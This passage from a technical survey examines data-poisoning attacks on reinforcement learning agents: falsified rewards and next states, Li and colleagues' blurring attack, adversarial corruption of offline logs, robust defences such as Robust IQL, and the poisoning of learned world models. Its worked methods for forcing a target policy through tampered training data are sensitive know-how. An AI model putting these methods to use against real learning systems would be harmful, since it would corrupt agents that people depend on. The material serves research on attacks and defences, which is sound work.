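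Shared features can protect a learner even when rewards have a wide range. If an unwanted action's features are the average of two target actions' features, its reward in the linear model must be the average of their rewards. The attacker cannot lower that reward without also changing the reward of a target action.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust to a target policy if ε* is zero or negative. The name is slightly too strong, because they prove only that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists attacks that involve little tampering in such an environment, even though it has no special defences.

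They tried the test on simulated control tasks, including a running robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. A neural network learned features that made each task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the test classified as attackable and 100 it classified as robust, then attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. In the three tasks with continuous motion, the attacker achieved the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of the attackable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. However, the same task could be attackable after one training run and robust after another, so the result describes the learned features more than the task. The test was less reliable when ε* was close to zero. On artificial problems with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1, strong noise in the reward weights reduced its accuracy to 60%.

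### Comparison of the two attacks

The table compares the attacks on a tabular certainty-equivalent learner with n records of the altered action in the altered state. The limits on a single edit leave out the effects of returning to that state.

| | Reward-only poisoning | Transition poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the Bellman equation | Adds to the action's value directly | Changes which state's value the learner counts |
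| Largest effect of one edit on Q(s, a) | Unlimited, or 1/n if rewards lie between 0 and 1 | γ(V_max − V_min)/n |
| Target policies the attacker can force offline | All, if every reward is open to change | Only some |
| Finding the cheapest attack | Convex problem | Generally non-convex, but convex if the target's transitions stay unchanged |
| Learned kernel | Stays accurate | Becomes false and can mislead the learner in later tasks |
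| Effect of scaling up all rewards | The attacker needs larger changes | The attacker needs the same number of edits |
| Learner that knows the reward function | Can ignore the false rewards | Still learns the false kernel, but may notice a contradiction |

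## The attacker's estimation problem when the environment is unknown

The calculations for forcing a target policy used a transition kernel that the attacker either knew or estimated by counting transitions in a finished log. An attacker who intercepts the records of an agent that is still learning has neither the kernel nor a finished log. The attacker sees one next state at a time and must decide immediately whether to falsify it, without knowing how likely the other outcomes were.

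An attacker that doesn't know the environment knows its own rule for changing records but not the transition kernel that results. If it replaces only some of the next states, the others still follow the true kernel, so the learner's estimate is a mixture that is partly unknown to the attacker. (An attacker that replaced every next state would know exactly what the learner was going to learn.) The attacker therefore can't write down the altered kernel, so it can't use the Bellman equation to check whether the target policy looks best to the learner. Li and colleagues designed their attack for this situation.

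### Blurring the next state

Their attacker sets a number δ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for each state and action. When a record of that pair arrives, the attacker draws a state at random from the reachable set, giving each member the same chance. With probability δ it writes this state into the record, and otherwise it leaves the true next state in place. The learner then sees the kernel

P̄(s'|s, a) = (1 − δ(s, a)) P(s'|s, a) + δ(s, a) / |S'(s, a)|

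for every s' in the reachable set, where |S'(s, a)| is the number of states in the set. The attacker can follow this rule without knowing P.

This scheme gives the attacker less control because it sets only one number for each state and action. The attacker can make an action's outcomes look more evenly spread than they are, but it can't choose which outcome to favour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme allows only "one-dimensional adjustments". The attacker can only move the action's value between its true value and the value it would have if all reachable states were equally likely.

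Blurring can't make the learner prefer action b at Start, whatever the value of δ. Action a leads to Good 80% of the time there, and b 50%. Full blurring lowers a's apparent chance of reaching Good to 50% and its value from 7.2 to 4.5, which only ties it with b. Blurring has no effect on b because its outcomes are already evenly spread. Flipping 31 chosen records in a finished log, however, did make the learner prefer b.

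Blurring does much more damage when a bad outcome is possible but very rare. In the driving example, suppose the left turn can lead to the street beyond or, once in a million turns, to a crash. With δ = 0.4, the attacker selects 40% of the records and draws "crashed" as the next state in half of them, so the learner sees a crash in about 20% of turns. The turn's value falls to 7.2, and the car takes the longer route.

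A less restricted attacker could draw the false state from any distribution, for instance by always reporting Bad after action a. But it would then have to know which states the learner values least, and it would have more numbers to tune for every state and action.

### The attacker's optimization problem

Li and colleagues let their attacker falsify rewards too. It has three sets of unknowns: the false rewards r̄, the blurring levels δ, and the action values Q̄ that it wants the learner to end up with. It looks for the values that minimize

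½ Σ (r̄(s, a) − r(s, a))² + ½ ρ Σ δ(s, a)²

The weight ρ sets the price of changing next states relative to the price of changing rewards. Two conditions apply for every state and action:

- Q̄(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s'|s, a) Q̄(s', π†(s')), which is the Bellman equation for the target policy π† in the falsified data.
- Q̄(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̄(s, a) + ε for every action a other than the target action.

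The second condition contains no probabilities, so the attacker can always check it. Li and colleagues replace it with a penalty in the attacker's objective. Whenever an unwanted action's value comes within ε of the target action's value, the penalty is the square of the shortfall. The weight on this penalty grows as the attack goes on. Penalizing the squared mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation in the same way gives wrong answers when the attacker has only samples.

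### The double-sampling problem

The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For action b at Start, it should be zero. The reward is 0, the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance, and γ is 0.9, so the right side is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which equals Q.

An attacker that doesn't know the probabilities has to use the next state it has just seen. If that state is Good, the right-hand side appears to be 9, which is 4.5 too high. If it is Bad, the right-hand side appears to be 0, which is 4.5 too low. These errors cancel on average, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error. But each error squared is 20.25, so the average squared error is 20.25 even though the equation holds exactly.

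In general,

average squared error from single samples = (true Bellman error)² + γ² Var(V(s'))

where Var(V(s')) is the variance of the next state's value. In the example, the variance is 25 and 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the formula, for a version of the Bellman equation that favours random behaviour, from the fact that the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. More data does not remove the extra term. Averaging over a million records only gives a more precise estimate of 20.25.

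A constant error of 20.25 would not affect which solution came out lowest, but the variance depends on the values of Good and Bad, which the attacker does not know. A search that minimizes squared errors from single samples can therefore lower its total error by giving all the next states similar values. Suppose the search adds up the squared errors for action b, for staying in Good and for staying in Bad, with equal weights. The lowest total puts Good at 5.12 and Bad at 4.88, when their true values are 10 and 0.

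The same thing happens when the attacker improves its unknowns with gradient steps, as Li and colleagues' attacker does. The derivative of a squared error is twice the error times the derivative of the error, and both factors contain an average over next states. To estimate the product correctly, the attacker needs two next states drawn independently from the same state and action, one for each factor. The table shows the four equally likely combinations for the derivative with respect to Good's value.

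| Next state used for the error | Next state used for its derivative | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2 × (−4.5) × (−0.9) = 8.1 |
| Good | Bad | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 2 × 4.5 × (−0.9) = −8.1 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 |

The average is 0, which is correct because the Bellman error is zero. An attacker who has only one next state uses it in both factors, so only the first and last rows can occur. Their average is 4.05, and the search wrongly lowers the value of Good.

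A simulator can supply the second sample if it can return to a state and repeat the action. A live environment moves on after each action, and Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that it can be returned to an earlier state. When states are continuous, the agent may never be in exactly the same state again. When there are only a few discrete states, the difficulty is less serious because the agent keeps returning to the same ones. An attacker that had stored the true next state from an earlier visit could use it as the second sample.

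This problem long predates research on poisoning, and there are several ways around it. Q-learning avoids it by adjusting only Q(s, a) and treating the training target as fixed. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) calls this kind of update, which uses only part of the gradient, a "semi-gradient". A semi-gradient doesn't suit Li and colleagues' attacker, which needs to know how changing one state's value affects the rewards it must falsify elsewhere. In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu and Ying (2019) build a substitute for the missing sample from the randomness of later steps, and show that this comes close to the correct method when the transition kernel varies slowly from state to state.

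Another remedy is to estimate the extra term and subtract it. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) analyses a method that trains a second function to predict the average value of the next state. For action b this function would learn the value 5. The squared deviations from 5 average 25, and subtracting 0.81 × 25 leaves the correct squared error of 0. If the second function can't represent the true averages, the method subtracts too much and makes the squared error look smaller than it is. Li and colleagues rejected a related approach because it adds too many auxiliary unknowns when there are many states and actions.

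*Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the problem disappears in deterministic systems because there is no average to estimate. This doesn't help this attacker, which can falsify next states only where an action has several possible outcomes.

### Making the reward the lower-level variable

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the search into two levels. The upper level chooses Q̄ and δ. The lower level takes these as given and finds the false rewards that make the Bellman equation true:

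r̄(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − γ Σ P̄(s'|s, a) Q̄(s', π†(s'))

This is the rearrangement that Ma and colleagues used to work backwards from action values to rewards, except that the kernel is now unknown. The lower level still minimizes a squared Bellman error, but it adjusts only r̄. Changing r̄ by 1 changes the Bellman error by 1 whatever the next state is, so the second factor in the gradient no longer contains an average, and one sampled next state is enough to estimate the gradient. The variance still adds 20.25 to the squared error in the example, but this doesn't depend on r̄, so it doesn't affect which r̄ is best.

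In practice, the attacker keeps a running average of the reward it needs to report. Suppose it wants the learner to value b at 8.2, which is 1 more than a, without blurring any next states. The required reward appears to be 8.2 − 9 = −0.8 each time b leads to Good, and 8.2 − 0 = 8.2 each time it leads to Bad. The average settles at 3.7, which is the right false reward because the next state contributes 4.5 on average, and 3.7 + 4.5 = 8.2.

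Blurring can reduce the reward change. If the attacker fully blurs the outcomes of a, a appears to be worth 4.5, so b needs a value of only 5.5 and a false reward of 1. With ρ = 2, the attacker's cost falls from 6.8 to 1.5.

At the upper level, the attacker must work out how the required rewards change with δ and Q̄. For δ, it must compare the average value of the true next states with the unweighted average value over the reachable set. It can estimate the first from the next states it observes and calculate the second from its list of reachable states. If the unweighted average is higher, blurring makes the action look better and reduces the reward the attacker would have to add.

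The gradient for Q̄ is harder to estimate. Raising the value of a state also raises the value of every action that might lead there, so the attacker has to offset the change with lower rewards for those actions. To do this exactly, it would need to know how likely each state and action is to lead to that state, which Li and colleagues call an "inverse probability". Their attacker estimates this from the records as they come in, making one update for the state and action where each record began and another for the state where it appears to end.

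The exact gradient for Q̄ still seems to involve a product of two averages, because it multiplies this probability by the required reward change, which itself depends on an average over next states. The attacker avoids this by using the stored running average of r̄, which earlier samples have already smoothed. The substitution is accurate only if r̄ adjusts quickly enough as Q̄ and δ change. Li and colleagues have not proved that it does, and they leave the convergence of their algorithm to future work.

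This solution also depends on the attacker being free to change rewards, since r̄ can then take whatever value makes the Bellman equation hold. An attacker who could falsify only next states couldn't use δ in place of r̄, because δ must stay between 0 and 1 and often no value in that range would satisfy the equation. Using Q̄ instead could bring back the double-sampling problem, as Li and colleagues note. So the method does not solve the estimation problem when the attacker can poison only transitions.

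### The maze experiment

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. The agent can try to move in four directions, but with probability 0.7 it stays where it is. The reward is −1 for each move, −5 for entering a grey square, and 10 for moving down into the destination. The discount factor is 0.9. Without the attack, the agent moves right at square (1, 1) and avoids the grey squares. The attacker wanted it to move down at that square and take a route through the grey squares.

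The attacker didn't know the transition probabilities and used no knowledge of the agent's algorithm. The margin ε was 1.0 and the weight ρ was 2.0. The attacker raised the reward for moving down and lowered the reward for moving right. Over five runs, the agent learned to move down at (1, 1), where it valued moving down 1.0 more than moving right. Its action values converged to the Q̄ that the attacker had chosen.

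They also varied ρ and recorded the effect on the move down from (1, 1). With a higher ρ, the attacker falsified fewer next states and changed the reward by more. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use ρ to choose which kind of change to make less noticeable. The rewards had to change more when there were fewer false next states, which indicates that the false next states contributed to the attack.

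It is unclear how much the falsified next states contributed, because the attacker also changed rewards throughout. False rewards alone can force any target policy on this kind of learner if their size is unlimited, so the attack could have succeeded without changing any next states. The experiment did not include a run with the true rewards, which would have tested the transition changes separately.

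Blurring can't change much in this maze anyway. A move in an open direction fails with probability 0.7, leaving the agent in place, and succeeds with probability 0.3. Even with δ = 1, the attacker can only change these probabilities to 0.5 each. Blurring can therefore only make a move look more reliable than it is, which helps when the attacker wants the agent to choose that move. But if moving right leads to a better square than (1, 1), blurring makes that move more attractive, so the attacker has to use the reward to discourage it.

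The experiment also avoided some of the difficulty of a live environment. In each iteration, the environment generated one transition for every state and every action. The attacker could therefore have taken two independent next states from two successive iterations, although the two-level method is meant to remove the need for two such samples. A real agent visits some squares far more often than others, and once it has adopted the target policy it rarely takes other actions. The attacker's estimates for those other actions would improve slowly, and the updates would give more weight to the actions the agent takes most.

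In a maze of this size, the attacker can take the simpler approach of estimating P by counting. It sees each true next state before changing it, so it can estimate P as a model-based learner would and then use the methods for a known environment. An attacker in the same position does this in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to a state-action pair. After 100 attempts at a move, the estimated chance of success would typically be off by about 0.05, and after 10,000 by about 0.005.

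Counting would also need little extra memory. Li and colleagues' attacker already stores a list of reachable states for every action, so it would only have to add a count to each entry. A comparison with a counting attacker would have shown whether the two-level method reaches its goal with less data or less tampering.

### Other attackers without a model

An attacker can also work without the transition probabilities by estimating values instead. The attacker Sun and colleagues designed in 2020 changes the states, actions or rewards in an agent's latest batch of experience. It sees the true trajectories before altering them and trains its own value network on them. Its value estimates can be better than the learner's, because the learner's network trains on the false data.

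Because the next batch doesn't exist yet, this attacker plans only one policy update ahead. It keeps a copy of the learner's policy, or an imitation if the real one is hidden, and simulates the update with and without the false data. It can poison only a limited number of batches, so it chooses those where the difference is largest. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that planning one update ahead may miss a better long-term plan.

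Experiments tested the attack on four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. It reduced the agents' rewards more than random tampering, which sometimes helped them learn. In two of the tasks, the attacker could also make the agent adopt a target policy of always going right. Hiding the learner's policy from the attacker weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The state attacks changed observed states in general, so the results don't isolate the effect of false next states.

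*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one of two further attacks that change the real environment. The attacker knows the environment but not the learner. It changes the height of squares in a hilly grid world, which affects how easily the agent can move between them. The attacker practises on a stand-in agent whose algorithm it knows, then uses the resulting strategy on the real one. Strategies practised on one of three algorithms achieved more than 80% of the intended actions against the others.

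*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. The attacker records trajectories and trains a neural network to compress each one into a short list of numbers, from which two other networks must predict the agent's actions and the next states. It then adjusts the environment until the list for the agent's behaviour resembles the list for the behaviour the attacker wants. The method doesn't need an explicit transition kernel, and it also works with continuous states.

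In the grid world, this attack succeeded about as often as one by an attacker that knew the dynamics. In a simulated lunar landing, the attacker controlled the wind and wanted the spacecraft to hover beside a flag instead of landing. A DQN agent came close to the intended trajectory after two changes to the wind, 80 episodes apart. The attacker could learn to make smaller changes to the environment, but this took longer. Training in the grid world took 800 episodes when the attacker gave half of the weight in its objective to keeping changes small, compared with 300 when it gave a tenth.

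This attacker doesn't know the environment, but during training it can experiment by repeatedly restoring the original environment, starting again with a fresh agent and trying different changes. Li and colleagues' attacker has to learn from a single agent while the attack is under way. Li and colleagues also object that the 2022 attack doesn't include a workable way to change the environment's parameters.

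Some attackers avoid estimation. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), one version of the attack randomly relabels the states the agent observes, which requires no knowledge of the kernel. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studied attackers that replace the agent's actions, in both known and unknown environments.

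Reward attacks need less information about the dynamics than transition attacks do, and more of the work on unknown environments deals with them. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that an attacker who starts without knowing the environment or the learners can do nearly as well as one who knows both. Their attacker explores before attacking, and Li and colleagues argue that it is hard to decide when to switch. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward attacks that don't require such knowledge to deep reinforcement learning.

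Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the reward attacker an estimation method that resembles Li and colleagues' lower level. The attacker first chooses the values it wants the learner to have. It then uses regression on the observed next states to estimate how much of each action's value will come from later steps, and sets the false reward to the difference between the chosen value and this estimate. Since the chosen values stay fixed during the regression, the double-sampling problem doesn't arise, and the attacker doesn't have to learn the full transition model.

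After this first stage, the attacker switches to penalizing unwanted actions. If both stages succeed and several other conditions hold, the total tampering over T episodes grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the bound grows about eightfold when the number of episodes grows sixteenfold. The conditions include a particular type of model-based learner and enough exploration for the regression to work. If this procedure fails, a different attack might still succeed.

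## Why corrupted next states are hard on value estimates

An attacker who only wants an offline learner to perform badly may not need to know anything about the environment. If the learner estimates values with a neural network, random noise in the recorded next states can be enough. Learners that store values in a table are less exposed, because the table contains only real states, whose values lie within a limited range.

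### How a false next state becomes an extreme target

A deep offline learner trains a network Q(s, a) to match the target r + γV(s'). In implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm, V is a separate network that trains only on the states where records begin. In a clean log, V has normally trained on s', because the following record begins there. If an attacker replaces s' with s̃' in a single record, the target becomes r + γV(s̃'). There may be no record that begins in s̃', in which case V has to extrapolate.

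The value network's extrapolation can be far off when a state has many variables. The state of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, consists of eleven numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds. If noise shifts each number separately, each may stay within its usual range while together they describe a posture and motion the robot never reaches. The network still outputs a value for this state, and that value may be much higher or lower than any return the agent could obtain.

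Training then spreads the error. Q(s, a) moves towards the false target, V(s) moves towards Q(s, a), and V(s) is part of the target for every record that leads to s.

A learner can limit the error from false next states by capping its values. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, study a tabular Q-learner that collects a batch of records before each update and keeps its action values within a fixed range, so the value of a false next state must also lie in that range. They prove that the resulting error grows in proportion to the share of false next states, whereas false rewards of unlimited size cause an error that grows with the square root of their share. At a share of 1%, the square root is 10%. However, the next-state error increases faster with the effective horizon. Their simulations corrupted rewards and next states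 together, so they don't measure the effect of false next states alone.

### Mean, median and Huber loss

An extreme target's effect on the value estimate depends on the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. Most value learners use squared error, which pulls the estimate toward each target in proportion to the error, so a target that is off by 100 pulls 100 times as hard as one that is off by 1.

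Suppose a learner has ten records of one action in one state, with true targets of 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10. An attacker changes the next state in one record whose target is 9, and the network gives the false state such a low value that the target becomes −91. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, which drops from 9 to −1, while minimizing absolute error gives the median, which stays at 9.

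The Huber loss is a compromise between the two. For an error x and a threshold δ, it is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Errors up to δ are therefore treated as they would be under squared loss, but beyond δ a larger error has no more influence on the estimate. The table uses δ = 1 and also gives results for when the attacker alters three of the records in the same way.

| False records | Mean | Median | Huber estimate |
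|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 of 10 | −1 | 9 | 8.86 |
| 3 of 10 | −21 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

The Huber loss can misestimate an action's value when the outcome is random. At Start, action a leads to Good in 80 of 100 records and to Bad in 20, so the targets are 9 and 0 and the correct value is their mean, 7.2. With δ = 1, the Huber estimate is 8.75, because the loss downweights the real risk of reaching Bad much as it would downweight an error. The 31 flips from Good to Bad then lower the Huber estimate to 0.96, while the mean falls only to 4.41. The Huber loss protects against extreme targets but not against false next states with ordinary values. This weakness doesn't show up in the simulated robots researchers usually test, because there the same action in the same state always has the same result.

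### Corrupting each part of the record separately

Yang, Zhong and colleagues designed the experiments that later studies of corrupted offline data follow. They took standard logs for three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, recorded while another agent was learning to move. In each experiment they corrupted one part of the data, either the states, actions, rewards or next states, in a random 30% of the records. They then trained several offline learners on the corrupted data and tested each in the true environment with four random seeds.

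The noise shifted every variable in the states, actions and next states by a random amount of up to one standard deviation in either direction. The researchers replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 because offline learners tended to withstand smaller changes. The experiments therefore compare four kinds of corruption at sizes the researchers chose, and an attacker may not find all four equally easy to achieve or hide.

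The table shows average scores over the three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Imitation copies the recorded actions. EDAC trains many Q networks and uses the lowest estimate. CQL lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data.

| Corrupted part | Imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 |
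| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 |

All three value learners scored lowest when next states were false, and all three did worse than plain imitation. The harm to IQL varied widely between robots, with scores of 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper. EDAC was highly sensitive even when only 10% of the next states were false.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues traced the problem to the training targets. They calculated the kurtosis of 2,048 targets from trained IQL agents. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher number usually means heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In the example with ten targets, a single false record raises the kurtosis from 2.5 to 8.1.

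False next states sharply raised the kurtosis of the targets on Hopper and Walker2d, while false rewards barely changed their distribution. Scores were generally lower where the tails were heavier. False next states probably had the larger effect because they enter the target through V, which has no fixed limit, while a false reward enters directly and could not exceed 30 in these experiments.

### What imitation gives up

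Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy to repeat the recorded action in each state. It uses only the recorded states and actions, so false rewards and next states don't affect its training data, and its score is 23.8 in both rows. Over all four kinds of random noise, its average loss was 0.4%. An attacker can still harm it by falsifying actions. Changes designed to do damage cut its HalfCheetah score from 35.8 to 14.0.

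The drawback of this protection is that imitation copies good and bad actions alike, including the other agent's clumsy early attempts in the logs. It does much better with better logs. When an expert produced half the data, imitation averaged 70.1, although IQL reached 83.5 even with 30% of the next states corrupted.

In harder tasks, imitation may achieve nothing. Yang, Zhong and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot that must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Imitation scored 0 in all four mazes, while IQL averaged 18.1 even though 20% of its next states contained noise of up to 0.3 standard deviations.

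### Why IQL resisted the other kinds of corruption

IQL sits between imitation and full value learning. It estimates Q and V, and then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where β was 3 in these experiments. Actions that look better than usual for their state get more weight. False values can change the weights, but they can't easily push the policy towards actions unlike any in the log. EDAC instead adjusts its policy towards whatever action has the highest estimated value, including one that its networks happen to overrate.

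Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted 10% of every part of the record in an experiment that supports this explanation. When they kept IQL's way of learning values but trained the policy to maximize Q directly, the score fell almost to zero, well below the score from imitation. Changing how IQL learned its values lowered the score less.

The weights still depend on the value estimates. With β = 3, an error of 1 in Q(s, a) − V(s) multiplies or divides an action's weight by about 20, so heavy-tailed targets can lead the policy to copy the wrong records.

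One of IQL's safeguards makes this worse. IQL trains two Q networks and uses the lower of their estimates. The estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records, so using the lower one reduces the influence of those records, and this helped against most other kinds of corruption. With false next states, the estimates differ so much that using the lower one keeps reducing V. The lower V reduces the next round of targets, and on Hopper the values became increasingly negative. A version of IQL with only one Q network performed better under this kind of corruption.

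### The repairs in Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues made three changes to IQL and called the result Robust IQL. First, they rescaled every state variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that variables with large values would not dominate. Second, they replaced the squared loss for Q with the Huber loss. Third, they trained three or five Q networks and used a low quantile of the networks' estimates instead of the minimum.

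If five networks value an action at 9.2, 9.0, 8.8, 8.5 and −40, the minimum is −40, but the 0.25 quantile is 8.5, the second-lowest estimate. Using the quantile keeps the learner cautious when the networks disagree, without letting one extreme estimate determine the result. The Hopper experiments with false next states used the median.

| Robot, with random noise in next states | IQL | Robust IQL |
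|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.7 | 43.1 |
| Walker2d | 17.7 | 78.2 |
| Hopper | 1.3 | 51.5 |
| Average | 18.6 | 57.6 |

Across all four kinds of corruption, the average rose from 43.6 to 60.0, and training took only about 6% longer. The gain was largest for corrupted next states. Robust IQL did worst with false current states, averaging 39.4.

Removing one change at a time showed that rescaling helped with all four kinds of corruption. The Huber loss mattered most for false rewards and next states, and the quantile mattered most for false states and actions.

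The protection is probably weaker in practice, for two reasons. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the Huber threshold, the quantile and the number of networks separately for each robot and each kind of corruption, which a developer can't do without knowing which part of the data is false. They also prove that the Huber loss recovers the correct action values as the amount of data grows, but they assume that the errors in the targets average to zero. An attacker who always lowers the targets violates that assumption.

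### Later methods

TRACER, a method from late 2024, adds little protection against false next states. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. It learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. TRACER treats a wide distribution as a sign of corruption and gives the record less weight in part of its training.

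On the same three robots with random noise in the next states, TRACER averaged 56.5, about the same as Robust IQL. Its advantage was clearer when all four parts of the record were corrupt at once, where it averaged 24.5 to Robust IQL's 20.3 over random and adversarial corruption. This difference may be because TRACER's additional training terms model the states, actions and rewards, while next states affect it only through the usual targets. There is also limited evidence that TRACER can recognize corrupt data. The test compared the average spread for groups of 32 clean and 32 corrupt records, which doesn't show that it can identify a single false record.

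He et al. studied agents that learn from a log and then continue learning online. They corrupted 30% of the log and altered new records with 50% probability as the software stored them. They found that corruption gives the policy heavy tails too, so it assigns some probability to many poor actions. This matters little when the agent always takes its most probable action, but wastes time when it explores. Robust IQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though its targets were better behaved.

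RPEX keeps the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and RPEX penalizes a proposal if its estimated value is low and the policy that proposed it rarely chooses it. The next table gives average scores for agents that started from Robust IQL.

| Corrupted part | Before online learning | Robust IQL continued online | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
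| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

RPEX helped much less with false next states than with false rewards because, according to He and colleagues, better exploration doesn't repair the targets, which the new false records continue to distort. In a separate test on Walker2d, RPEX raised the score from 80 to 98.9 when all the new records were true. When 30% of the new next states contained noise of up to two standard deviations, further practice lowered the score from 80 to 77.8.

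Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained IQL's V network to find parameters where small changes do not raise the loss much. This increased IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random noise. They corrupted either states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, but never next states, so the result doesn't show whether the method helps with false next states.

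### Random noise and adversarial next states

Random noise raises some values and lowers others, for good and bad actions alike. Yang, Zhong and colleagues therefore also tested an adversarial version, in which the attacker first trains an EDAC agent on the clean log. For each selected record, the attacker then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to search for the next state that this agent values least, keeping every variable within one standard deviation of its true value. The resulting errors all tend to lower the targets.

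| Learner, with false next states | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| IQL | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| Robust IQL | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| TRACER | 56.5 | 53.8 |

The search halved IQL's score but made little difference to the two robust methods. On Hopper, Robust IQL scored higher against the adversarial version (65.7) than against random noise (51.5), though its results varied widely between seeds. With changes of up to two standard deviations, Robust IQL did clearly worse against the adversarial version, scoring 29.9 on Hopper compared with 45.8 under random noise of the same size. He and colleagues also tested adversarial next states during online learning on Hopper, where RPEX did better than the methods they compared it with. Their attacker took only two steps of gradient descent for each record.

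Even the adversarial version is much weaker than attacks that aim at a target policy. The attacker chooses the false states carefully but picks the records at random, and lowers the value of good and bad actions alike. At Start, a similar attacker would pick 30 of each action's 100 records at random and change every Good among them to Bad. On average this falsifies 39 next states and lowers the apparent chance of reaching Good from 0.8 to 0.56 for action a, and from 0.5 to 0.35 for action b. A learner that averages its targets would then value a at 5.04 and b at 3.15, and would still correctly choose a. An attacker who also chooses which records to falsify can reverse that choice by changing 31 next states.

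## Poisoning the world models of deep reinforcement learning agents

The offline learners in those experiments used next states only to compute training targets. Deep agents that plan also use next states to train a world model, so a false next state directly distorts their model of the environment, as it does for a learner that counts transitions.

### Planning with a learned model

TD-MPC2 is a well-known agent of this kind. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tested it on 104 control tasks with the same training settings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

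TD-MPC2 doesn't predict raw sensor readings. An encoder first turns the readings into a list of numbers, the latent state, which should contain what the agent needs for control. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the sensors supplied between 17 and 223 readings, depending on the task, and the latent state had 512 numbers. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the encoded next state from the record:

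Σ ‖s' − P_ψ(s, a)‖²

Here s and s' stand for latent states, and ψ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Other networks learn to predict rewards and values.

The agent makes a new plan at every step. In Hu and colleagues' setup, it considers 512 sequences of three actions, 24 proposed by a learned policy and the rest random. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state. It then draws new sequences close to the best ones. After six rounds, the agent carries out only the first action of the winning sequence and observes the real result.

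Replanning limits the damage from a wrong model, because every plan starts from a true observation and errors can build up over only three predicted steps. Searching for the best sequence increases the damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The planner can choose a bad sequence that the model rates as excellent, even if the other 511 predictions are accurate. *TRAP* (2026) describes a test-time attack on such planners and treats their comparison of predicted futures as the main target.

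### Why fine-tuning exposes the model

Hu and colleagues' attacker alters the records that a developer uses to fine-tune a pretrained world model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) also pretrains a world model and then fine-tunes it, using a visual model with 350 million parameters.

An attacker can reach the fine-tuning records more easily than the pretraining data, and each fine-tuning record also has more influence. In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues pretrained the world model on a million true transitions and fine-tuned it on 5,000, of which the attacker could alter 500. Those 500 records are 0.05% of all the training data but 10% of the fine-tuning data, which alone determine the update.

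### Finding a harmful model

Hu and colleagues' attack, SWAAP, first searches for a harmful world model, then for data that will move the victim's model towards it. It uses two steps because searching directly for the most harmful false next states would mean fine-tuning the model and running the planner again for each candidate.

The first stage looks for parameters ψ that minimize

J(P, θ*(ψ)) + λ L(P_ψ, P)

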